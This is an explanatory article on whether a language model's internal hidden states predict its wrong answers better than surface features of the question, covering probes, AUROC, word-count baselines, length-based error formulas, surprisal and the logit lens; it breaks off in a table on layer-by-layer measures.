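# Predicting a neural network's errors from its internal states during reading or from surface features of the input

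## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network that processes text computes a series of internal states before it produces an answer. These states are lists of numbers that anyone running the network can record, and researchers use them to predict whether the answer will be wrong. Much simpler surface features of the input, such as the length of the question, can also predict errors. The question is whether the internal states predict them better.

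Suppose a language model, which is a network that predicts the next piece of a text, is asked, "How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3?" The correct answer is 33, but this model is going to write 34. Two observers try to predict the error before the model writes anything. One sees only the text, which is thirteen words long, poses a counting problem and contains no rare words. The other sees only the numbers inside the model. Each has the same kind of record for a few thousand earlier questions, marked to show which ones the model got wrong, and can use any pattern in those records. Which observer predicts the model's errors better?

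The first observer works with surface features, which are properties of the input text that can be computed without running the network under study, such as length, word frequency or word counts. The second works with hidden states. "Error" here means a wrong final output on a task, whereas "prediction error" means the mismatch between the next word a reader expected and the word that came. A model may make large prediction errors on a question, giving half its words a low probability, and still answer it correctly.

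### How a network reads

Text enters a network as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A recurrent network takes them one at a time and updates a single vector as it goes. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, give the simplest version:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

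Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current word, $h_{t-1}$ is the state from the previous word, and $W$, $U$ and $b$ are numbers that training has fixed. The tanh function keeps each result between −1 and 1. Hupkes and colleagues gave their networks bracketed sums such as ( 5 − ( 2 + 3 ) ), with every bracket, numeral and operator as a separate word. That sum has nine symbols, so the network passes through nine states and computes its answer from the last. Each state was a list of fifteen numbers, which had to hold everything the network retained of the sum so far.

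Transformers, the design behind today's language models, work differently. A transformer is a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has its own vector, and a mechanism called attention lets a position draw on the vectors of other positions. In most language models, attention runs only from later tokens back to earlier ones. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, a single pass over an input of $T$ tokens then gives $T$ vectors at the last layer, and the vector at position $t$ depends only on the first $t$ tokens. The same holds at the layers below. The vector at the sixth token is therefore the same whatever comes seventh, so a researcher can lay the vectors out in order and treat them as a record of word-by-word reading, even though the computer processed all the positions at once. This doesn't work for networks whose attention runs both ways, such as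 the older model BERT, where the vector for the third word already depends on how the sentence ends.

A *hidden state* is a network's vector of activations at one layer and one position of the input. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a question of twenty tokens produces 640 hidden states, each with thousands of numbers.

### Probes

People can't predict an error by looking at the numbers in a hidden state. Researchers therefore train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from the hidden state. Hupkes and colleagues introduced the name "diagnostic classifier", which older papers use. Their example of a property is sentence length. A researcher runs the network on many sentences, records after each word how many words it has read so far, and trains a classifier to recover that count from the hidden state.

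To predict errors, the recipe has the same shape. Run the network on a few thousand questions and store the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. Mark each answer right or wrong. Then fit the probe on part of the questions and test it on the rest. The network itself stays frozen throughout; only the probe learns. The commonest probe is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and turns the sum into a probability of success:

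$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot h}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ until $p$ tends to be high for questions the network got right and low for the others. A probe has thousands of weights and often only a few thousand training questions, so it can easily fit accidents of its training data. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on questions it has not seen. The layer should also be chosen without using the test questions. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) train a separate probe for every layer and for several token positions, choose the best one on a validation set, and use the test set only once. Choosing the best of a hundred probes on the test questions themselves would give a misleadingly high score even if none of them could predict the network's errors.

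### What counts as an error

The probe needs a label for every question showing whether the model answered correctly, and the way to assign that label depends on the task. For maths, Lugoloobi and colleagues use a small program to extract the final answer from the model's response and compare it with the known solution. For programming, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) runs the model's code against a set of tests and labels it pass or fail.

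But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore work with several labels. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes its most probable next token, so there is one answer to grade. Under majority voting, it answers $K$ times and the most frequent answer is graded. A third label is the success rate, the share of the $K$ answers that were correct. Say the model answers the counting question five times and gives 33, 34, 33, 31 and 33. The majority vote is correct and the success rate is 0.6, but the greedy answer could still be 34. An error label therefore depends on the question, the model and the way answers are drawn from that model, and changing any of these changes the probe's target.

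### AUROC

Both observers give each question a score, and the usual measure for comparing the observers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained it for radiologists as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient receives a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a network's errors, it is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure.

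One can compute the area under the ROC curve by hand. Suppose the network answered three questions correctly and two incorrectly, and a predictor had given the successes scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the failures scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. Hanley and McNeil's rule counts a pair as 1 if the success has the higher score, 1/2 if the scores tie and 0 otherwise.

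| | Failure scored 0.6 | Failure scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success scored 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Success scored 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Success scored 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were halved, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, although the predictor would now give its safest question a 45 per cent chance of success. A predictor with a good AUROC can therefore still give inaccurate probabilities. But AUROC does not reward a predictor for forecasting success every time. If a network is right nine times out of ten, such a predictor has an accuracy of 90 per cent but an AUROC of only 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

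The area under the ROC curve is also less precise when the sample is small. Hanley and McNeil calculated an area of 0.893 from one radiologist's ratings of 109 brain scans, with a standard error of 0.032. If a network rarely fails, there are few failures to compare with its successes, so the standard error is larger.

### When to measure

A researcher can record hidden states at three different moments, and results from one moment do not automatically carry over to another.

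An *incremental state* is the network's hidden state after a given word or token of the input, or a quantity computed from it. Only measurements taken after each word or token can show where in the input the processing starts to go wrong. Hupkes and colleagues trained their classifiers on the whole sequence of these states. Ashok and May (2025) include a similar experiment with a language model in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, training on the state at every token of the question.

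The *end-of-prompt state* is the hidden state after the network has read the entire input and before it produces any output. Most studies of language models use only this state. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses the state at the last token of the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues choose among the last few tokens, which are the fixed markers that a chat system puts after the user's question to open the model's turn. The end-of-prompt state is the last of the incremental states, so a probe on it may predict the error well without showing which word in the input caused the problem.

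*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the states over the prompt together with those over the first 16 to 128 tokens of the model's answer. At that stage, an observer who reads the text also has more information, and can see, for example, a mistake in the second line of working. This comparison therefore uses only states from before the answer begins: the state after each word of the prompt and the state at the end of the prompt.

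### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A paper can claim that internal states predict errors, that they predict errors better than surface features do, or that they add information about errors that surface features lack. Some invented AUROCs show how these three claims differ.

| Surface features alone | Hidden states alone | Both together | What the numbers support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Hidden states predict errors, and nothing more |
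| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.82 | Hidden states add something but are not better |
| 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Hidden states are better, and also add something |

If hidden states predict errors better than surface features do, adding them to the surface features must improve the prediction, because a well-fitted combination does at least as well as hidden states alone. Hidden states can also add something without being the better predictor, as the middle row shows. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports its comparisons in this layout, with an AUROC for each predictor, one for both together, and the increase. Psycholinguists use a more formal version, the nested comparison, in which they first fit a model with the simple predictors and then measure the gain from adding one more.

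Whether a probe predicts errors better than surface features, or adds to what they predict, depends on which surface features it is compared with. A probe that outperforms a word count may still do worse than a prediction based on which words the question contains.

The claim that internal states predict errors is weak on its own, because the network computes its hidden states from the input, so they can carry every surface feature of that input. Suppose the network gets long questions wrong more often than short ones, and its hidden states reflect length. A probe will then use length to score well above 0.5, but a simple word count could have done the same. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* raises this concern about its own probe. It addresses the concern by using linear regression to subtract the part of each number in the hidden state that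 prompt length explains, then training the probe on what remains.

A theorem supports this worry for transformers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The proof covers language models with one-way attention and smooth components, starting from random weights and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. It allows exceptions, for instance when someone gives two vocabulary items exactly the same vector. Outside such cases, the last hidden state identifies the whole prompt, including its length, topic and every word. The theorem doesn't show that a simple probe can recover all of this, because two different states may be almost identical.

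If everything in a network's hidden states comes from the text, the states cannot hold more information about the network's errors than the text does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result that no computation on a piece of data can increase the information it holds about something else. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use it to show that a network's states hold at most as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. The states might still predict errors better than the text if the information is easier to extract from them. Pimentel and colleagues concede that "ease of extraction" may differ, but they leave it for others to define.

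Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. Their example is an encrypted message. It contains the enemy's plans in full, and it is useless to a reader who cannot break the code; after decryption the same information becomes usable. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that an observer is able to use, all linear classifiers for example, and measure how much an input $X$ improves the observer's best possible forecast of an outcome $Y$:

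$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term on the right is the lowest average penalty the observer can reach without seeing $X$, and the second is the lowest it can reach after seeing $X$. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the actual outcome. Unlike ordinary information, the difference between the two terms can grow when someone processes the data first. A network processes the text with weights that an observer of the text does not have, so an observer with limited tools can predict more accurately from the hidden states than from the text.

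Nothing guarantees that a network's internal states will predict its errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts an error with a refusal to answer. A refusal is the model's own decision, so the computation that produces it must contain some trace of it. Correctness is a relation between the output and the world, which the model need not represent anywhere. In the opening example, the states that lead to "34" might look just like those that lead to a correct answer.

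### Why the answer matters

The practical aim is to predict errors before the model produces any output. Lugoloobi and colleagues note that long step-by-step reasoning on every question is expensive, and that estimating a model's success rate by sampling requires generating several full answers. With a forecast made from the prompt, a system could send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. Ashok and May want early-warning systems that flag a coming failure, such as an answer in the wrong format, before the model has generated a token. If surface features forecast errors just as well, however, these systems don't need hidden states. A word counter takes almost no compute and also works on commercial models whose owners give no access to the internals.

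Probes are of scientific interest because they might show whether a network represents its own coming failure. An AUROC above 0.5 is far from enough to show this, because a probe that detects only the length of the question can also score above 0.5.

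## What surface features of the input can predict

Methods that predict errors from the input text alone range from a word count to a second neural network. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which people who read the questions barely beat random guessing when they predicted where GPT-4 would succeed. The paper calls a predictor trained on a language model's past successes and failures an *assessor*. Its baseline assessors use neither the model's answers nor its activations.

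### From word counts to embeddings

The table lists the usual surface features, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Feature | What it captures | What one needs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | How many words or tokens the input has | A counter |
| Word frequency | How common or rare the words are | A frequency list from a large body of text |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | Which words occur, with extra weight for rare ones | A collection of other inputs |
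| Structural counts | Nesting depth, or the distracting nouns between subject and verb | Usually a parser |
| Sentence embedding | The approximate meaning of the whole input | Another trained network |

The features are ordered by how much of the text each can reflect, so a later one doesn't predict errors better on every task. Researchers often combine several. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that predicts when a language model grades other texts reliably. Its features include word, sentence and paragraph counts, readability formulas, and counts of words such as "could" and "should".

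A simple frequency count can be a better predictor than a quantity computed from a network. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, describes a study by Lau and colleagues of how acceptable people find the sentences in a syntax textbook. The best predictor was the frequency of the rarest two-word sequence in the sentence, which did better than the probability that a recurrent network gave to the whole sentence. However, the study predicted human judgements rather than a network's errors.

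TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives every word $w$ in an input $d$ a weight:

$$\text{tf-idf}(w, d) = \text{tf}(w, d) \times \ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(w)}$$

Here $\text{tf}(w,d)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the input $d$, $N$ is the number of inputs in the collection, and $\text{df}(w)$ is the number of inputs that contain $w$. For example, a collection might contain two questions, "Which river is the longest river in Peru?" and "Which city is the largest in Peru?"

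| Word | Weight in the first question | Weight in the second question |
|---|---|---|
| which, is, the, in, Peru | 1 × ln(2/2) = 0 | 1 × ln(2/2) = 0 |
| river | 2 × ln(2/1) = 1.39 | 0 |
| longest | 1 × ln(2/1) = 0.69 | 0 |
| city | 0 | 1 × ln(2/1) = 0.69 |
| largest | 0 | 1 × ln(2/1) = 0.69 |

Each question becomes a list of numbers with one entry per word in the vocabulary. Logistic regression can then take this list as input, as a probe takes a hidden state.

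TF-IDF's extra weight for rare words can make predictions worse. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, used word counts to predict the correct answers to questions in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. TF-IDF generally did worse than raw counts and was not the best choice on the validation data for any benchmark. They point out that TF-IDF reduces the weight of common words, which may be most closely tied to the answer.

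Structural counts, unlike word counts, depend on word order. The brackets in a sum show its nesting depth, but to count the nouns between the subject and verb of an English sentence, someone first has to identify the subject. Automatic parsers can do this for thousands of sentences, but Linzen warns that they get worse on syntactically complex sentences, which are the ones researchers want to find.

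An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a simple version that averages the GloVe vectors of a question's words. GloVe is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. Averaging ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. Modern embedding networks process the whole sentence and can give the two different vectors.

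A parse and an embedding count as surface features here because neither requires running the network under study. But a large embedding network may contain information about which questions are hard for language models in general, which makes it a much harder baseline to beat than a word count.

### Distracting nouns

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, showed early on that a network's errors can vary with a structural feature of the input. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. They call an intervening noun an *attractor* if it differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does. They trained a small recurrent network to read a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predict whether it would be singular or plural. They tested the network on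 about 1.2 million sentences, using a parser to find the subjects and attractors.

The network's overall error rate was only 0.83 per cent. Errors depended much more on attractors than on the distance between subject and verb. When no noun came between the two, the error rate stayed almost flat as the gap grew to 15 words, and was 0.4 per cent for singular subjects and 1 per cent for plural ones. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the rates were 6.5 and 5.4 per cent. With four attractors, the error rate was 17.6 per cent.

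Relative clauses were also associated with more errors. With a single attractor, the error rate was 3.2 per cent without a relative clause, 9.9 per cent with one that began with a word such as "that", and 25 per cent with one that omitted that word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

Despite this strong effect, checking for attractors would catch only a minority of the network's errors, because attractors are rare. About 95 per cent of the sentences have none, according to Linzen. If the network fails on roughly 6 per cent of the sentences that do, those failures make up about a third of its errors. A predictor that only checked for an attractor would then have an AUROC of about 0.65, since in most pairs of a success and a failure neither sentence would contain one.

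Linzen and colleagues also trained a language model and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. It failed on 6.78 per cent of the sentences overall and on more than half of those with four attractors. Larger recurrent networks later did far better, but Linzen reports that their error rate with four attractors was still about ten times their rate with none.

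### A formula for errors that grow with length

Distance was a poor predictor of agreement errors, but length works much better on repetitive tasks. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, derive a formula that gives a language model's accuracy from the length of the task. They study tasks such as adding two numbers or reversing a list, in which the model repeats a simple step and needs only a few tokens at each one. They make four assumptions:

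1. On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of an ideal one that never makes a mistake.
2. Just before each output token, the two transformers' vectors differ by an "error vector". The model writes a wrong token exactly when this vector is longer than a threshold $\tau$.
3. The largest error vector in an answer has $q$ independent components, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance $v$.
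4. The variance grows with the length $c$ of the task, so that $v = \sigma^2 c^{2\alpha}$.

The whole answer is correct if even the largest error vector stays below the threshold. Its squared length is a sum of $q$ squared normal variables, and the chance that this sum is smaller than $\tau^2$ is the accuracy $a$:

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^{2\alpha}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{q\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

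$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, an integral from zero to infinity, and $\gamma$ is the same integral with the value after the comma as its upper limit. Raju and Netrapalli interpret $r$ as the noise that each token adds, and $q$ as the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong, such as towards one of a few competing digits. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how the noise adds up, and is 1/2 if the small errors are independent and partly cancel, or 1 if they are all in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli set it to 1, which leaves $r$ and $q$ to fit for each model and task.

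When $q$ is 2, the formula simplifies to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With $r$ = 0.0001, it gives an accuracy of 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at length 100 and 22 per cent at length 200. Accuracy stays near 1 at short lengths and then drops quickly. A simpler formula that gives every output token the same independent chance of error did not fit the data well.

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 at each length. The formula fit well in most of the 24 combinations of model and task, although it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. It failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspect that this model adds numbers of different lengths in different ways. When their prompt forced it to follow one written algorithm, the formula worked again.

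The data support the shape of the curve better than the explanation for it. Setting $\alpha$ to 1/2 fits equally well on average, and Raju and Netrapalli prefer 1 because the resulting values of $q$ are easier to interpret. Some are still puzzling. For addition with the written algorithm, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a $q$ of 0.56, and it is hard to see what half a direction would mean. The formula also describes average accuracy at a given length, so it can't predict which of two equally long sums the model will get wrong.

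### Nine ways to make algebra harder

Length usually grows together with other things that make a problem hard. Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tried to separate them by generating algebra problems that vary one feature at a time. Their nine features are:

- the length of the expression
- its nesting depth
- the difficulty of the operators
- the number of parallel results to hold before combining them
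- the number of operations inside each branch
- the number of possible solution methods
- the number of identical terms to count
- the number of steps that each depend on the one before
- the number of digits

They tested seven models with between 8 and 235 billion parameters, the newest of them from spring 2025.

All seven models solved every problem up to a nesting depth of 4. At depth 5, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku fell to 67 per cent. At depth 7, only Qwen3 235B still did well, solving 67 per cent, and at depth 8 it solved 17 per cent.

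To test parallel results, Patil and colleagues used sums of products such as 3 × 2 + 6 × 5, increasing the number of products to calculate before adding. Every model scored 100 per cent with up to 12 products and zero with 30. The largest model failed at the same point as the smallest, despite having about thirty times as many parameters. They conclude that the transformer design sets the limit.

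That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because the experiment doesn't fully separate the number of products from length. A sum of $K$ products takes $4K - 1$ tokens in their notation, so moving from 12 products to 30 also lengthens the problem from 47 tokens to 119. On plain sums with no products, accuracy started to break down at about 75 tokens. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3 235B stayed above 40 per cent accuracy on plain sums until they reached 501 tokens. The same difficulty arises when Patil and colleagues treat length as a mere proxy for depth and for the number of dependent steps, because a longer sum always needs more additions.

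Some of the reported scores also don't match the stated number of problems. Patil and colleagues say that they used 50 problems at each level, so every score would have to be a multiple of 2 per cent. But they report scores of 17 and 67 per cent, which would fit one and four correct answers out of six. The exact points of collapse are therefore uncertain, even if the general pattern holds.

### Word cues that give away the answer

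Some benchmarks contain word patterns that point to the correct answer. A model that relies on these patterns should fail more often where they mislead, so word counts would predict its errors. To test this, Pacchiardi and colleagues split benchmark questions by whether their word-based classifier had found the correct answer, and compared the accuracy of language models on the two groups. On some benchmarks where the classifier did well, models were more accurate on the questions it got right. There were exceptions in both directions, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

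*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, September 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions whose current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. A logistic regression used six features of each answer: the number of negation words, whether it opens with a negation, the share of hedging words, word count, average word length and variety of vocabulary. The classifier had no access to the question, but it still separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9 per cent.

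Most of the signal came from negation. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. This makes sense for a benchmark about misconceptions, where the true answer often denies the misconception.

The figure of 0.715 measures how well surface features predict whether a prepared answer is true. It doesn't directly measure how well they predict a network's errors, because no network had to answer the questions. It is still relevant because a classifier that uses hidden states can pick up the same cues. Namjoo and colleagues trained such classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on new pairs in which the false answer had the negations and hedges. With the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier chose the true answer in only 26.7 per cent of pairs, compared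 with 50 per cent for guessing. After training on a subset of TruthfulQA with most of these cues removed, it reached 45.0 per cent. The accuracy of some classifiers, such as the one for Qwen2.5-1.5B, hardly changed.

### One forecast for two networks

A surface predictor uses only the text, so unless it is fitted separately to each network, it gives the same forecast for two networks even if one answers the question correctly and the other doesn't. With the values that Raju and Netrapalli fitted for list reversal, their formula gives Gemini 2.5 Flash about a 16 per cent chance of reversing a list of 100 items correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 86 per cent. The difference comes entirely from the fitted values of $r$ and $q$.

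*PredictaBoard* notes that training an assessor requires a set of successes and failures from each language model, so refitting one means collecting a new set. A probe needs such a set too, but it reads the model's hidden states. If a developer trains a model on last month's election results, questions about the election still contain the same words, so a surface predictor will make the same predictions until someone refits it. The hidden states on those questions can change as soon as the model is trained, although a probe fitted before the update may misread them.

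## Quantities computed from the network while it reads

Researchers who can run the network can use its hidden states to predict errors in many ways. Most measures in this section reduce the states to one number per word, such as how improbable the network rated the word or how much the hidden state changed. A probe instead uses every number in a hidden state and is trained on past errors to weight them.

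### Surprisal and next-word entropy

At every position of the input, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, even where the prompt already contains that token. It rescales the last layer's hidden state, multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one column for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$p(\cdot \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(h_{L,t-1})\,W_U\big)$$

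$L$ is the number of layers and LN is the rescaling step. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" a model gives "mat" a probability of 1/2 and "chair" a probability of 1/4. The surprisal of "mat" is then 1 bit and that of "chair" is 2 bits, because each halving of the probability adds one bit. When a word consists of several tokens, researchers add up the surprisals of the tokens, as Riccio and Maturo (2026) do in *The Depth of a Prediction*.

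*Next-word entropy* is the surprisal that the model should expect on average before it sees the word. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025), in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?*, write it as a sum over the vocabulary $V$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{w \in V} p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) \log_2 p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

In the example, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A high value means that the model spreads its probability over many words. Entropy doesn't depend on which word comes next, so a researcher can compute it at the end of the prompt, whereas the surprisal of the answer's first word can be computed only once the model has written that word.

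The sum can't be computed in full, because language models predict tokens, and tokens can combine into endlessly many words. Most researchers use the entropy of the next word's first token instead. Clark and colleagues compared this shortcut with a better estimate, for which they sampled 512 possible next words from the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and averaged their surprisals. The shortcut always gave lower values, and the gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions, so the shortcut also distorts comparisons between positions.

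Surprisal is a poor guide to how much computation a network is doing. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2025) gives the example of a random sequence, where surprisal is high at every step but no computation would improve the network's predictions. Entropy at the end of a prompt can also mislead. If the correct answer is 33, a model that might begin with "There", "The" or "33" has high entropy even though all three openings could lead to that answer, while a model that is nearly certain to write 34 has low entropy despite being wrong.

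Researchers often average the surprisal over all $T$ words of a prompt:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s(w_t)$$

This average is an internal quantity because each term comes from the network's own hidden state at one position. It is a single number, like a word count, but it can't be computed from the text alone, and another network would give the same prompt a different average. But surprisal taken from a different language model is a surface feature, as is an embedding from another model.

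Rare words tend to have a high surprisal, so the average may predict errors only because word frequency does. The average also doesn't show which words were hard to predict. A prompt whose four words have surprisals of 2, 2, 2 and 2 bits has the same average as one with 1, 1, 1 and 5, but only the second contains a word the model gave a low probability.

### How far the hidden state moves

One can also follow the hidden state itself, at one chosen layer, as a point that moves each time the network reads a word. *Displacement* is the length of each move:

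$$d_t = \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert$$

The double bars stand for straight-line distance in a space with one dimension for each number in the hidden state. A high value means the state after this word is very different from the state after the previous one. Displacement does not measure the direction of the move.

Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, takes direction into account with *trajectory extrapolation error*. The method fits a straight line to the hidden states after the last three words, extends the line by one step, and measures how far the actual state lies from that point. With three states, the least-squares fit reduces to a short formula for the extrapolated state $\hat{h}_t$:

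$$\hat{h}_t = \frac{4h_{t-1} + h_{t-2} - 2h_{t-3}}{3}, \qquad e_t = \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert$$

If a hidden state has only two numbers and the last three states were (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), extending the line through them by one step gives (3,0).

| Next state | Displacement | Extrapolation error |
|---|---|---|
| (3,0): continues along the line | 1 | 0 |
| (2,0): stays where it is | 0 | 1 |
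| (2,1): turns off at a right angle | 1 | √2, or about 1.41 |

A state that doesn't move can therefore have a higher extrapolation error than one that moves. The first and last rows have the same displacement but very different errors.

Barenholtz computed these measures mainly from the middle layer of the small GPT-2, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, on ten stories totaling about 10,000 words. Extrapolation error had a correlation of only 0.16 with displacement and 0.044 with surprisal, so the three measures are high for different words. Words with low surprisal and high extrapolation error were often connectives such as "and", "as" and "that", which are common but open a new part of the sentence. Words with high surprisal and low extrapolation error included rarer ones that fit the story's theme, such as "ocean".

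The evidence that the hidden state travels along a path, as the measure's name suggests, is weak. Barenholtz compared the direction of the fitted line with the direction of the next step, using the absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At the middle layer, the average was 0.44 for the current word and 0.10 one word later. Barenholtz compares the 0.44 with a chance level of 0.029, the value for two unrelated random directions.

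That chance level is too low, because the fitted line and the next step share a state. If $h_{t-1}$ lies far out on one side, the line points towards it and the next step tends to lead back. Hidden states scattered at random around a fixed point would give a similarity of about 0.5 for the current word and close to 0 one word later. The steps would mostly point backwards, but taking the absolute value hides this. The figure of 0.44 is therefore not evidence that the hidden states were moving in a consistent direction. Barenholtz concedes that the direction is gone after one word and interprets the measure as local continuity, but that interpretation also needs a comparison with random scatter.

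Distances also depend on the layer and the network, so a displacement of 50 may be large in one model and small in another. The two measures predict human reading times with opposite signs in GPT-2, but with the same sign in Pythia, another family of language models. Barenholtz attributes this difference to how the two families encode word position.

### From the first layer to the last

Other measures stay at one position in the text and follow the computation up through the layers. They rely on the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The lens takes the step that normally converts the last layer's hidden state into probabilities and applies it to an earlier layer $\ell$:

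$$p_\ell(\cdot \mid w_1, \dots, w_t) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(h_{\ell,t})\,W_U\big)$$

This gives a provisional prediction of the next token at every layer. At the last layer it is the model's ordinary output.

The conversion step was only ever meant for the last layer, so an early layer may contain an answer in a form that the lens can't decode. The *tuned lens* tries to fix this. It has a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which researchers train so that the layer's prediction comes close to the final one:

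$$p_\ell(\cdot \mid w_1, \dots, w_t) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(h_{\ell,t} + A_\ell h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

Neither lens is fully reliable. Riccio and Maturo report that in GPT-2 and a similar model, OPT, the logit lens gives the next word an absurdly high surprisal when applied before the first layer. They also note that the tuned lens's developers now describe their released versions as severely undertrained.

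Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, use the logit lens to follow the competition between two answers. Asked for the capital of Illinois, a model might at first favour Chicago, the largest city, and only later Springfield, the correct answer. At each layer, they subtract the log probability of the incorrect answer $v_I$ from that of the correct answer $v_C$, using the first token of each:

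$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(v_C) - \log p_\ell(v_I)$$

A positive value means that the correct answer is ahead. *Time to decision* is the earliest layer from which the correct answer stays level or ahead until the end:

$$\text{TTD} = \min\{\ell^* : \Delta_\ell \geq 0 \text{ for all } \ell \geq \ell^*\}$$

If there is no such layer, TTD is $L$, the number of layers. Hu and colleagues write "max" instead of "min", but they describe the measure as the point where a consistent preference begins, which is the minimum. The maximum would be $L$ for every question on which the correct answer is ahead at the last layer.

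*Change of mind* measures how far the incorrect answer was ahead at its strongest point before losing ground. Let $m$ be the lowest value of $\Delta_\ell$ at any layer. Then:

$$\text{CoM} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \geq 0 \\ \min\{0, \Delta_L\} - m & \text{if } m < 0 \end{cases}$$

Three invented questions put to a model with six layers show how the two measures behave.

| | $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_6$ | Time to decision | Change of mind |
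|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer ahead throughout | 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct answer overtakes late | −0.5, −1.5, −2, −0.5, 1, 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Incorrect answer pulls further ahead | −0.5, −1, −1.5, −2, −2.5, −3 | 6 | 0 |

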